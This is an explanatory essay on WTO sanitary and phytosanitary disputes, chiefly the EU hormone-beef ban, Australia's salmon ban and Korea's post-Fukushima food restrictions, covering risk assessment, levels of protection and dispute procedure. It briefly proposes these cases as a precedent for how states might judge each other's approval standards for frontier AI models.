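# WTO sanitary and phytosanitary disputes as a precedent for judging AI approval standards between states

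## The SPS Agreement, WTO disputes and the quarrel over hormone-treated beef

Governments use the World Trade Organization (WTO) to agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. Its treaty on health rules, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), came into force with the WTO itself on 1 January 1995. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. Under the treaty, a member state may decide how much risk to accept from food, pests and disease, but it must base its rules on an assessment of that risk, and other members can challenge those rules before a WTO tribunal. The best-known challenge concerned beef from cattle that had received growth hormones, a dispute that began before the treaty existed.

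### The beef ban

The quarrel over hormone-treated beef began with veal in the 1970s. Producers in France illegally used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, and people in Italy also came to suspect veal after reports of hormonal irregularities among adolescents there. Consumer organizations called for a boycott, and the veal market suffered badly. This account comes from the 1997 report of the WTO tribunal that first heard the case, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025).

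In July 1981 the European Communities (as the EU was then known in trade disputes) passed a first directive that prohibited farmers from giving animals substances with a hormonal action and banned the sale of meat from treated animals, domestic or imported. But according to the WTO's appeal report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the regulation of five hormones that make cattle grow faster was left to the member states until the Communities had studied them. Three of these, oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone, occur naturally in animals and people. The other two, trenbolone acetate and zeranol, are synthetic imitations. A sixth hormone, the synthetic melengestrol acetate (MGA), fell under the general ban from the start.

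The study, by a scientific group under Professor G. E. Lamming, concluded that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them under appropriate conditions. In June 1984 the European Commission therefore proposed to permit those three under controls and to re-examine the two synthetic ones. The European Parliament and the Council of Ministers rejected the proposal. In December 1985 the Council banned all five for growth promotion by directive. The European Court of Justice annulled the directive on procedural grounds in February 1988, but within two weeks the Council had re-enacted substantially the same text as Directive 88/146. The import ban took effect on 1 January 1989. A directive of April 1996 replaced the earlier ones and kept the ban.

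Parliament's reasons are clearest in the Pimenta Report, which it adopted in March 1989. The committee behind it held that only a ban would restore confidence in meat. It also argued that the scientists' reassurance depended on conditions of use that real farms would not meet, because inexperienced people would inject the wrong doses without supervision. Much of the disagreement was therefore about farm practice, which toxicology could not settle. The Commission's own 1995 conference again found no evidence of risk to consumers from the natural hormones, and found residues of the two synthetic ones well below the levels regarded as safe.

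US regulators have approved growth hormones for cattle since the 1950s. *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) estimates that about two-thirds of all American cattle, and 90% of those on feedlots, receive them. Treated animals grow faster on less feed and produce leaner meat. The European ban effectively cut off US beef exports to the Communities, which then had large and costly beef surpluses, and many Americans thought the health argument was a pretext. European cattle producers supported the ban partly because they feared cheaper imports. But the ban applied to them too, and consumer alarm had come first, so the evidence is consistent with both protectionism and concern about health. The United States tried and failed to settle the matter through an older trade agreement's dispute procedure in 1986–87, and in 1989 it imposed 100% tariffs on $93 million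 worth of European goods.

In July 1995 the argument reached the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body that sets food standards under the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO). Governments there considered draft standards for five of the six hormones, all but MGA. Spain, speaking for the EU countries, moved to adjourn the debate and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the standards passed by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions, according to the Commission's report of the session. The European observer called the secrecy regrettable and questioned the value of Codex standards adopted this way.

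The new standards set maximum residues for zeranol and trenbolone at 2 micrograms per kilogram of muscle and 10 micrograms per kilogram of liver. Codex considered any limit "unnecessary" for the natural hormones, since the human body makes the same substances in variable amounts. Europe tolerated no residue from growth promotion.

According to the WTO (1997) summary of the case, the United States requested consultations, the formal first step in a WTO dispute, six months later, on 26 January 1996. Canada did the same on 28 June, according to a parallel WTO (1997) summary. Both countries alleged breaches of Articles 2, 3 and 5 of the SPS Agreement and of three other trade agreements.

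### What the SPS Agreement was for

Before 1995, the main law on such matters was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in operation since 1948. GATT members could not treat foreign goods worse than domestic ones, or one foreign supplier worse than another, but an exception in Article XX(b) allowed measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". These rules were hard to apply to a ban like Europe's, which on its face treated domestic and foreign producers alike. In GATT's 47 years, governments asked only one panel to consider a health measure of this sort.

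In a 1998 explanation that Weiler and colleagues also reprint, the WTO Secretariat said the negotiators worried that governments under pressure to shield domestic producers would find health rules a more tempting way to do it once the trade round had lowered other barriers. Such rules are also hard to challenge, because they are technical and few outsiders can tell whether the health reason is genuine. The negotiators therefore wanted to stop governments from using health rules as disguised trade protection, without taking away any state's right to protect health, and they intended science to distinguish the two. Members lodged ten complaints under the agreement in its first three years.

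The SPS Agreement applies only to SPS measures, which Annex A defines by their purpose. A measure must protect life or health within the state's own territory from pests, from diseases carried by animals, plants or their products, or from additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed. Measures against other damage from the spread of pests also count. Almost any form of measure can qualify, including a law, a testing requirement, a quarantine or an approval procedure. A limit on pesticide residues is an SPS measure, but a rule on nutrition labels normally is not. It falls under a separate agreement on technical barriers to trade, which allows governments to cite a wider range of aims, including national security. Animal welfare and consumer preference are also outside the SPS Agreement, which mattered in the beef case because European politicians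 had cited both.

Seven provisions do most of the work in what follows:

- Article 2.2: a state may apply an SPS measure only as far as health requires, and may not maintain it without sufficient scientific evidence.
- Article 3: states base their measures on international standards where these exist, but may aim for stricter protection if they can justify it.
- Article 5.1: every measure must rest on a risk assessment appropriate to the circumstances.
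- Article 5.5: a state may not make arbitrary distinctions between the risks it accepts in different situations if the result is discrimination or disguised protection.
- Article 5.6: a measure may not restrict trade more than the state's chosen level of protection requires.
- Article 5.7: where the evidence is insufficient, a state may act provisionally on what it has, but must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.
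- Article 8, with Annex C: inspection and approval procedures must run without undue delay, and no less favourably for imports than for similar domestic goods.

### Standards, and who decides how much risk is too much

The WTO does not write its own health standards. Annex A of the SPS Agreement refers to three outside sources: Codex for food, the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) for animal health, and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) for plants. The agreement uses WOAH's old name, the International Office of Epizootics. The IPPC is a treaty whose secretariat develops standards on plant pests with regional organizations.

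Codex standards are advisory, and a British agriculture minister told Parliament in October 1995 that the new hormone limits did not bind Codex members (Hansard, 1995). But the SPS Agreement had given Codex standards new legal weight. Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to a standard from one of the three bodies is presumed legal, while a state that sets a stricter measure may have to defend its reasons before a tribunal. That probably explains why Codex members fought so hard over a vote on zeranol limits in beef liver six months after the treaty took effect.

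The hormone vote also illustrates a distinction that recurs throughout this law, between assessing a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. A committee of independent scientists, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), assessed the risk. It reported in 1988 that residues of the natural hormones in treated meat were extremely low compared with what the human body produces every day, and too low to have any hormonal effect. Governments then had to decide whether to adopt standards on that basis, and they split almost evenly. They did so again over ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean, whose residue limits passed by 69 votes to 67, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

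Annex A distinguishes risk assessment from the appropriate level of protection. For food, a risk assessment is an evaluation of the potential for adverse effects on health. The appropriate level of protection is the level that the state deems appropriate, which, according to a note, many members call the "acceptable level of risk". Someone could agree with every figure in the JECFA report and still want no added hormones in their food. Real arguments are harder to classify. The Pimenta committee's point about careless injections came from politicians, but it belongs in the risk assessment because it is a claim about how likely harm is.

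### How a WTO dispute runs

Only governments can bring a case. The WTO's introductory page, *A unique contribution*, describes disputes as essentially about "broken promises". The tribunal rules on whether a state has kept to the treaty, not on whether beef is safe. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure, which is the same for nearly all WTO agreements.

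A WTO dispute begins with confidential consultations. The state that receives a complaint has ten days to reply and thirty to begin talks. If sixty days pass without a settlement, the complaining state may ask for a panel, the tribunal that hears the case first. In the hormones dispute, the two sides met on 27 March 1996 but did not reach a settlement.

A request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit. The Body must set up the panel no later than the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda, unless the members agree by consensus not to. A panel normally has three people, none of them citizens of the states in dispute unless those states consent. Under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement, a panel facing scientific questions should take advice from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties. The rules allow a panel at most nine months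 to report after it is set up. The panel on the American complaint took almost fifteen months, from 20 May 1996 to 18 August 1997, and found against the European Communities.

Either side may then appeal, but only on points of law. Three of the seven members of the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, hear each case, and they may uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. They have ninety days at the outside. That limit slipped too: the Communities gave notice of appeal on 24 September 1997 and the report, which upheld the panel only in part, appeared on 16 January 1998. (The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.)

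A report has no binding force until the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. In practice, adoption is close to automatic, because only a consensus against it can stop it and the winning state would have to join that consensus. The WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (1998) show that the members adopted the hormones reports on 13 February 1998.

The losing state then has thirty days to announce how it intends to comply. If it cannot comply immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time". An arbitrator sets the length if the parties cannot agree on it, with fifteen months as a guideline. Any later dispute over whether a new measure complies goes back to a panel, the original one if possible.

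Retaliation is the last resort. Once the compliance period has run out, the two sides negotiate over compensation, which is voluntary. If they have not agreed within twenty days, the complaining state may ask for authorization to suspend trade concessions, typically by raising tariffs on the other's goods. The amount must be equivalent to the trade harm, and arbitrators settle any dispute over it. Retaliation is supposed to be temporary, and it does not release the losing state from its duty to comply. The WTO cannot strike down a national health rule, so a government determined to keep one can do so by accepting the loss of exports. But a member may no longer decide on its own that another has broken the rules and punish it, as the United States did over beef in 1989.

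Approving AI models could raise the same kind of problem. Suppose a state keeps a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time) off its market, and the developer's home state calls the refusal protectionism. Officials on both sides may have read the same test results and differ only in how much risk they will accept. Someone would then have to judge the decision by a standard both states accept. Proposals for international oversight exist, but there is no binding international AI approval standard (a rule on what a developer must show before it may train, release or sell such a model). In food and agriculture, states with different attitudes to risk have been judging each other's decisions under a common treaty since 1995.

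## Each state's right to choose its level of protection, and the limits on that right

Australia let in foreign salmon without restriction until 1975. That year it banned imports of dead fish of the salmon family unless they had been treated in a way that its Director of Quarantine thought likely to keep disease out. The Director allowed commercial imports of heat-treated salmon but not of fresh, chilled or frozen salmon, which Canada wanted to sell. Australian officials therefore studied whether wild Pacific salmon could bring in fish diseases. They recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions in a 1995 draft, but recommended keeping the ban in their final report of December 1996, and the Director kept it. Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and largely won. Tribunals still rely on the appeal ruling, the WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon*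 (1998), for its account of the appropriate level of protection.

### Who sets the level, and how precisely

Annex A, paragraph 5, leaves the choice of the level of protection to the state that adopts the measure. The WTO Appellate Body held that this choice is the state's "prerogative" and that neither a panel nor the Appellate Body may substitute its own view.

A state may even choose zero risk, provided it has evidence that the risk it wants to eliminate is real. The Appellate Body made this clear in the salmon case, where it distinguished the evidence a state needs from the level of risk it may choose to accept. Its earlier ruling in the hormones case had left room for doubt. There it said that a risk assessment must deal with more than the theoretical uncertainty that always remains (science can never prove that a substance will do no harm), which could have been read to mean that no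 state could insist on eliminating a risk altogether.

Australia described its level of protection as "very conservative", aimed at reducing risk to "very low levels" but not to zero. Its ban, however, cut the risk from uncooked salmon to zero. The panel had presumed that a measure in force protects at least as well as the state thinks appropriate, so it inferred Australia's level from the ban. The Appellate Body rejected this inference because it assumes that every measure achieves its objective. The level of protection is the objective, and the measure is an instrument for reaching it, which may provide more or less protection than the state intended.

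This distinction is important because if a ban proved that the state imposing it wanted zero risk, hardly any milder measure could achieve that. The rule against needlessly restrictive measures would then be useless against bans, where it matters most.

No article expressly requires states to determine a level of protection, but the Appellate Body found an implied duty to do so, since nobody can assess whether an alternative measure would achieve a state's level if the state has none. A state may express its level in words rather than numbers, provided they are not so vague that the other rules become impossible to apply. "Very low levels" was precise enough. If a state has stated no level, or one that is too vague, a panel may infer it from the measure in force, so that a government cannot escape its obligations by staying silent.

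The Appellate Body added guidance in later cases and collected it in *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (WTO Appellate Body, 2019). A panel should normally give weight to the state's own description of its level, particularly if the state gave it before adopting the measure and has kept to it since. But the panel need not accept that description, and must look at all the evidence. Panels have been inconsistent about inferring a state's level from its measures, according to *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024). If a state with a ban did not state its level, a panel would probably attribute a very strict one to it. That would make acceptable alternatives hard to find, but it would also make any similar risk the state tolerates look inconsistent.

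The gap between a state's level of protection and its measures also causes a problem under Article 4, which requires an importing state to accept foreign safety methods that differ from its own if the exporter shows that they achieve the importer's level. One scholar, Scott, reads the salmon ruling as allowing an importer whose own measures fall short of its declared level to reject foreign methods that work just as well as those measures. Delev and Greaves Siew disagree, partly because the WTO's SPS committee has said that matching the effect of the importer's own measure is enough. On either reading, the exporter has to prove its case, and Delev and Greaves Siew count only thirty-six decisions recognizing equivalence since 1995.

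### International standards and stricter rules

Where an international standard exists, Article 3 gives a state three options. It may adopt the whole standard, in which case its measure "conforms to" the standard and is presumed legal. It may adopt only some elements, in which case its measure is "based on" the standard and gets no presumption, although a complaining state must still make out a case against it. Under Article 3.3, it may also aim for a higher level of protection than the standard provides.

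The hormones panel had treated the first two as the same. It held that a measure is based on a standard only if it gives the same level of protection, which Europe's ban did not, and it treated Article 3.3 as an exception to a general duty to follow international standards. On appeal, the Appellate Body rejected both readings in the WTO report of January 1998. The negotiators had used "based on" and "conform to" in different places and presumably meant different things by them. Article 3 also presents harmonization as a goal for the future. The panel's reading would have made advisory Codex standards binding, and the Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had agreed to that without much clearer language. The issue mattered to Europe because it had lost the Codex vote on hormones.

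The Appellate Body therefore called the right to set a higher level of protection an "autonomous right" and not an exception. It relied partly on the preamble, in which members say that they want harmonized measures without requiring any member to change its level of protection. The panel had expected Europe to justify its departure from Codex, as a party relying on an exception normally must. Because the right was autonomous, the complaining states first had to show that Europe had broken a rule.

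But this right has limits. Article 3.3 allows stricter measures "if there is a scientific justification, or as a consequence of" the level of protection a state has chosen in accordance with Article 5. Europe argued that its ban had a scientific justification and so did not need a risk assessment under Article 5.1. The Appellate Body found the article unclear but rejected this argument. The last sentence of Article 3.3 requires all such measures to comply with the rest of the agreement, and a footnote describes scientific justification in terims much like those of a risk assessment. The Appellate Body therefore admitted that the distinction between the two grounds might be "more apparent than real". Europe could choose a higher level of protection than Codex standards provided, but it lost because no risk assessment supported its ban.

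### Consistency between one risk and another

Governments are not consistent about risk. They ban one thing and wave through another that is about as dangerous, often because the two came up twenty years apart. Article 5.5 does not forbid this outright. The Appellate Body read it as making consistency a goal and not a legal obligation, since governments often set levels ad hoc as risks appear. A complaining state has to prove all of the following:

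- The state has set different levels of protection in situations that can sensibly be compared.
- The difference between those levels is arbitrary or unjustifiable.
- The measure results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

In the hormones case, the panel found several arbitrary differences in Europe's levels of protection. One was that Europe tolerated no residue of natural hormones from growth promotion but set no limit on the same hormones in ordinary food, even though eggs and broccoli can contain more of them than treated beef does. The Appellate Body rejected this comparison as absurd, because regulating the hormones naturally present in food would require massive government intervention in nature and in daily life. It also accepted that Europe could let vets give hormones to animals for treatment or breeding, because such use is occasional and Europe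 had imposed controls on it, including waiting periods and records for each animal.

Europe's treatment of carbadox and olaquindox was harder to explain. Farmers mix these antimicrobial drugs into the feed of piglets up to four months old, and the drugs also promote growth. The international expert committee on food additives had found that carbadox damages genes and causes cancer, yet Europe permitted both drugs with no residue limit. Europe argued, among other things, that the drugs were not hormones, that they came ready-mixed, which made them hard to misuse, that no alternative had the same effect, and that they left hardly any residue in pork. The panel's experts answered that the hormones also came in fixed doses, that carbadox might harm people who handled the feed, that at least one alternative was readily available, and that some residue always remains. The Appellate Body agreed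 with the panel that the difference in treatment between these drugs and the hormones was unjustifiable.

Europe still won on this article, because the United States and Canada had not shown that the difference led to discrimination or disguised protection. The panel had relied heavily on the size of the gap between allowing no residues and allowing unlimited residues. It also suspected an economic motive, since Europe had a beef surplus and wanted to limit supplies, while it had no pork surplus and cared more about competing abroad. The Appellate Body held that a large gap is only one piece of indirect evidence. It pointed to the documents behind the ban, which showed real public anxiety about cancer and black-market drugs, and to Europe's need to replace conflicting national rules with a single rule. Europe had stressed that the ban also applied to its own farmers and that nobody had suggested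 they had lobbied for it, although cattle producers did support it.

Nine months later Australia lost on the same article. It had banned uncooked salmon but admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for bait, often without controls. Australia objected to the comparison, but the Appellate Body replied that one disease in common is enough to make two situations comparable. The evidence before the panel suggested that the bait herring and ornamental fish were at least as risky as the salmon, so the difference in treatment was arbitrary.

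To decide whether the difference also amounted to disguised protection, the panel had added up a number of clues, which it called "warning signals" and "additional factors". The Appellate Body accepted five of them:

- The difference in levels was arbitrary.
- It was also large, with a ban on one side and open entry on the other.
- Australia had no adequate risk assessment for the ban.
- Officials had reversed their 1995 recommendation without explaining why, and the panel thought the change "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" from the salmon industry.
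- Australia did not seem to control the movement of salmon inside the country with similar strictness, although the Appellate Body gave this little weight.

It threw out a sixth, that Australia was discriminating between salmon and herring, because this merely restated the first.

The two rulings are consistent only up to a point. The Appellate Body called the lack of a risk assessment a "strong indication" that Australia's measure was not really about health. Europe's hormone ban also lacked one, but nobody drew that inference there. The difference is probably who bore the burden. European farmers had to give up the hormones too, and the public alarm was well documented. Australia's ban fell on imports, and its officials had changed their minds for no stated reason. Atik (2004), in *The Weakest Link*, treats inconsistency as the basis of the ruling against Australia, but an arbitrary difference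 was not enough by itself to condemn Europe, so whether it counted depended on the surrounding facts.

### The search for a less restrictive alternative

Article 5.6 takes the chosen level as given and asks whether the state could reach it with less damage to trade. A measure breaks the rule only if there is another measure that

1. is reasonably available, considering technical and economic feasibility,
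2. achieves the state's appropriate level of protection, and
3. is significantly less restrictive to trade.

If any of these is missing, the original measure stands. The alternative is used to test the measure, and a state that loses may comply in some other way.

The salmon dispute shows how easily a claim can fail on the second condition. Australia's own 1996 report had listed five options, from heat treatment to simply gutting the fish, so some alternatives were plainly available. But the panel had compared them with the heat-treatment requirement, which it mistook for the measure in dispute, and the Appellate Body reversed its finding. The Appellate Body then tried to settle the point itself but could not, because the report had not seriously evaluated how much each option would reduce the risk, so nobody could tell which of them would achieve "very low levels". It is slightly perverse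 that this failure to evaluate the options protected Australia here, since it had also lost Australia the argument about risk assessment.

Korea's restrictions on Japanese food led to a much fuller test of this right. After the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Korea required extra testing of Japanese foods other than fish and livestock products. In 2012 it banned Alaska pollock from one Japanese prefecture and Pacific cod from five. In 2013 it extended the extra testing to fish and livestock products, and banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. Japan challenged these measures and proposed a single alternative, which was for Korea to test for radioactive caesium and reject any food above 100 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Korea already used that limit, which was ten times stricter than the Codex figure.

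Japan argued that testing food for caesium alone was enough, even though the plant had also released strontium and plutonium. It reasoned that caesium made up by far the largest share of the release, so food with little caesium would have even less of the others. According to the Appellate Body's summary of the panel's 2018 report, the panel first looked at what had escaped from the plant and at Japan's monitoring data. Its experts agreed that food under the caesium limit would also be under the Codex levels for the other substances. The panel then estimated how much radiation Korean consumers would receive. Even if all their food came from Japan, the dose would stay below 1 millisievert a year (the millisievert measures the effect of radiation on the body). Japan's worst-case estimate was 0.94. Japanese products had made up only 0.37% of the Korean food market before the accident, so the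 actual dose would be far lower.

Caesium testing easily met the other two conditions. Korea was already testing samples from every Japanese consignment, and it did not deny that testing restricts trade less than a ban. In 2011 there were too few data to show that a caesium test would be enough, and in 2012 Japan itself considered the pollock and cod unsafe to sell. The panel therefore found that the measures from those years were lawful when Korea adopted them but became too restrictive as the evidence improved. It found the 2013 measures unlawful from the start, except for the ban on cod from two prefectures.

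All of this assumed that Korea's level of protection was 1 millisievert a year, but Korea had described it differently. It said it aimed to keep radioactivity in food at the levels found in the ordinary environment, without a major nuclear accident, and as low as reasonably achievable, with 1 millisievert as the upper limit. "As low as reasonably achievable" is a standard principle in radiation protection. The usual scientific model assumes that any dose may do harm, so the 1 millisievert limit is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a state could coherently want to stay well below it.

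The panel accepted Korea's description of its level of protection, which had three elements, but then said that Japan would succeed if its alternative kept the dose below 1 millisievert. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in April 2019 because the panel had neither tested the alternative against all three elements nor found, with reasons, that some were not really part of Korea's level. A dose "significantly lower" than 1 millisievert was not obviously as low as reasonably achievable.

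The Appellate Body came close to suggesting how the panel might have properly reached the same result. There was evidence that "as low as reasonably achievable" describes a process rather than a particular level of exposure, and the panel had noted no evidence that Korea had followed this principle before the dispute. The experts did not recognize Korea's definition of the ordinary environment. A panel might have concluded from this that the qualitative aims were too vague to count, and inferred Korea's level of protection from its general limits for food. But neither the panel nor the Appellate Body made that finding. The Appellate Body also did not reject the panel's estimates of contamination and dose, or declare that Korea's measures complied with Article 5.6.

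The trade lawyer Brewster and the economist Fischer describe Korea's victory as procedural. The Appellate Body also overturned the finding that Korea's measures discriminated against Japanese products (Canon Institute for Global Studies, 2019). Korea was still applying the measures when So (2020) reviewed the case in *Korea – Import Bans*.

### Do the limits take the choice away?

Many critics think that WTO tribunals intrude too far into decisions that belong to governments. They object that a state entitled to choose its own level of protection should not have to explain to three trade officials or lawyers why it fears hormones in beef more than drugs in pig feed. People do not rank risks by expected deaths alone. They mind some risks more because they did not choose them, and Article 5.5 recognizes voluntary risks as a special case. In *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World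 Trade Organization's Agreement*, Prévost (2023) points out that regulators may respond to public fears about a new technology without any protectionist aim, and warns that states will stop complying if tribunals take over their regulatory choices.

The reply is that someone must be able to identify protectionist measures, and that these rules make this possible without setting a limit on the level of protection. As Prévost also explains, the agreement prohibits only arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, so a difference with a legitimate regulatory reason is allowed. The rulings mostly support this. The Appellate Body did not tell Europe, Australia or Korea that its level of protection was too strict. Australia lifted its salmon ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules. According to Taylor, a compliance panel found that all but one of the provisions were based on appropriate risk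 analyses, and that the rules were now in line with those for comparable fish. Australia had to give up the ban but could still insist on a very low risk of disease.

That answers the objection for any single level of protection. It is less convincing about the consistency rule, which can prevent a state from keeping two policies side by side even if either would be lawful alone. The government may choose whether to tighten one or relax the other, but a tribunal may not accept "we simply feel differently about these two risks" as a reason for keeping both. How much this matters depends on the further requirement to show discrimination or disguised protection. In the hormones case, Europe was cleared of breaking the consistency rule because that requirement was not met.

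Deference to the importing state can also hurt the exporter, as it did in the Korean case. Japan persuaded the panel and its experts that a caesium test would keep Korean consumers below the limit, but it ended the case without a ruling on whether Korea's ban went further than it needed to. A ban on Japanese fish will always keep exposure lower than a caesium test can. If a state may define its level of protection as "as low as reasonably achievable", and nobody asks what is reasonable, no alternative to a ban is ever good enough. The rule against excessive vagueness is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if a panel applies it.

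## What counts as a risk assessment, and when a measure is based on one

A state may choose how much protection it wants, but it must show that there is a danger to protect against. Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires states to base every SPS measure on an assessment of the risk to life or health, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 5.2, assessors must take into account scientific evidence, production methods, inspection and testing, the prevalence of particular pests and diseases, the existence of areas free of them, environmental conditions, and quarantine or other treatment. Europe's hormone ban and Australia's ban on uncooked salmon both failed this requirement. Australia failed it again in 2010, over apples from New Zealand.

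A state that breaks Article 5.1 is presumed to have also broken Article 2.2, which forbids measures without sufficient scientific evidence. The reverse does not hold, because Article 2.2 is more general.

### Likelihood and potential

Annex A, paragraph 4, defines two kinds of risk assessment. In the first, the state must evaluate the *likelihood* that a pest or disease will enter the country, establish itself or spread, given the measures the state might apply. It must also evaluate the biological and economic consequences. In the second, which covers food, drink and animal feed, the state must evaluate the *potential* for harm to human or animal health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms.

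The Appellate Body used dictionary definitions to distinguish "potential" from "probability", which the hormones panel had treated as synonyms. Something has potential if it is possible, while probability is a matter of degree and implies a higher threshold. A food regulator therefore has to show that a substance could do harm in the way people actually consume it, but a quarantine officer has to assess how likely a pest is to arrive and spread.

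In the salmon case, the Appellate Body divided the pest definition into three steps. The state must

1. identify the pests or diseases it wants to keep out, and the biological and economic harm they could do,
2. evaluate the likelihood that they will enter, establish themselves or spread, and the harm that would follow, and
3. evaluate that likelihood under the different measures it might apply.

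Australia's 1996 report on salmon met only the first step. The definition for food risks has no equivalent of the third step, so a food regulator can satisfy Article 5.1 without comparing a ban with milder options. It may still lose under the separate rule against needlessly restrictive measures.

The treaty does not state why quarantine officers must meet a stricter test. One plausible reason is that almost any fresh fruit or dead fish could carry a pest, so if a mere possibility were enough, officers could justify keeping out nearly everything.

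### What the hormones ruling asked for

In its January 1998 report, the WTO Appellate Body relaxed the panel's demanding test for food measures at almost every point, but still ruled against Europe.

The panel had dismissed one expert's estimate of the cancer risk because it was a statistical range of zero to one in a million, not a "scientifically identified risk". The Appellate Body was unsure what this phrase meant, but said that if the panel was requiring a risk to reach some minimum size, it was wrong, because the treaty sets no minimum. A state may therefore act on a risk of one in a million, though not on the theoretical uncertainty that always remains.

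The panel had also treated risk assessment as purely scientific, in contrast to "risk management", in which politicians make value judgements. It classed the danger that farmers would misuse hormones as a matter of risk management and so left it out of the assessment. The Appellate Body pointed out that the term "risk management" does not appear in the SPS Agreement. Article 5.2 has a non-exhaustive list of factors to consider, including production and inspection methods, which nobody can study entirely in a laboratory. The Appellate Body concluded that a risk assessment should consider the risk "in the real world where people live and work and die".

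This supported the Pimenta committee's argument about careless injections, at least in principle. The Appellate Body added that assessors need not examine misuse in every case, but said that ruling it out in advance was a fundamental legal error.

The panel required evidence that European officials had taken a risk assessment into account when they adopted the ban or while they kept it, and it noted that the preambles to the directives cited none of the studies. The Appellate Body found no such requirement in the treaty. It held that "based on" describes an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, so it does not matter whether officials considered the assessment. A state may also rely on an assessment by another state or an international organization. This helps states defend rules written before the SPS Agreement, when drafters could not have known that they would need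 a risk assessment. It also means that a government can ban something for political reasons and look for the science afterwards, though the science still has to support the ban.

The panel compared the scientific conclusions implied by the ban with those of the studies and required them to match. The Appellate Body thought the comparison useful but the requirement too strict. It said the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning that they must reasonably support it, and called this a rational relationship between the two.

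A risk assessment does not have to reach a single conclusion and may set out both the mainstream view and a dissenting one. Governments usually follow the mainstream view, but a responsible government may act in good faith on a dissenting opinion from qualified and respected sources. The Appellate Body said this holds especially where the risk is life-threatening and people perceive it as a clear and imminent threat.

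In 2008, in a later round of the hormones dispute, the WTO Appellate Body explained how a panel should check a minority scientific view that a state relies on. The view does not need the support of most scientists, but it must count as legitimate science by the standards of the relevant field, as the Appellate Body recalled in its 2010 ruling on apples. The panel then asks whether the state reasoned from that science objectively and coherently, and whether the results of the risk assessment support the measure.

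### Why the ban still failed

The scientific evidence Europe cited included the Lamming report, the JECFA reports of 1988 and 1989, its own 1995 conference, and articles and opinions by individual scientists. The panel was willing to treat the Lamming and JECFA reports as risk assessments, but they did not support Europe's ban, because they had concluded that the hormones were safe for growth promotion if farmers followed good practice. A state may rely on someone else's risk assessment, but it cannot disregard the conclusions.

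Europe therefore relied heavily on 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO. They found a general risk of cancer from the hormones, but they dealt with categories of hormones, or individual hormones in general, and did not examine residues in meat from cattle given the hormones to promote growth. The definition of a risk assessment for food concerns harm from substances present in food, so the Appellate Body found the monographs relevant but not specific enough. According to the panel's experts, JECFA had already taken the same data into account, so the monographs complemented its reassuring conclusions and did not contradict them.

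The specificity requirement makes sense for hormones because the amount matters. A finding that oestrogens can cause cancer does not establish whether the traces in a steak add to the danger. But the requirement puts a state in a difficult position when nobody has done the specific study.

At a meeting in February 1997, Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, estimated the risk from treated meat. He said that about 110,000 of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. Several thousand of these cases might be related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, meat, plants and fungi. He estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen to promote growth, even if farmers used it as prescribed.

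In a footnote, the Appellate Body applied this rate to the EU's whole population of 371 million and concluded that up to 371 people could get cancer. The figure should be nearer 190, because Lucier's rate was per million women and about half of the population was male. Lucier also seems to have meant lifetime risk. If so, treated meat would cause two or three cancers a year across the EU, while the same women would have about 20 million breast cancers from all causes over their lives. Still, the footnote suggests that the Appellate Body did not think the risk too small to matter.

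The estimate counted for less because it did not come from any study of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle that Lucier had conducted or supervised. The Appellate Body held that a single opinion of this kind was not enough to "overturn" the studies that had examined those residues.

This is consistent with what the Appellate Body had said about minority opinions, since that passage refers to scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand". But "overturn" is an odd word. A government that relies on a dissenting view needs only reasonable support for its measure, not proof that the majority is wrong, and here the Appellate Body seems to have been weighing one side against the other. A proper study of residues that reached the same one-in-a-million figure would probably have had a much better chance of supporting the measure.

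The Appellate Body had just allowed Europe's argument about misuse, but the argument failed for lack of evidence. The Pimenta committee may have examined the problem scientifically, but the panel never received the original studies the committee had considered. At the 1995 conference's workshop on detection and control, only one paper systematically discussed the combination of misuse and poor control. It offered a theoretical framework and did not investigate what was happening at Europe's borders or on American and Canadian farms. The Appellate Body called it at best the beginning of an assessment. The panel also found that Europe had not shown that misuse would be harder to control if it permitted hormones under conditions than if it banned them. This was a serious gap because illegal use had started the veal scare.

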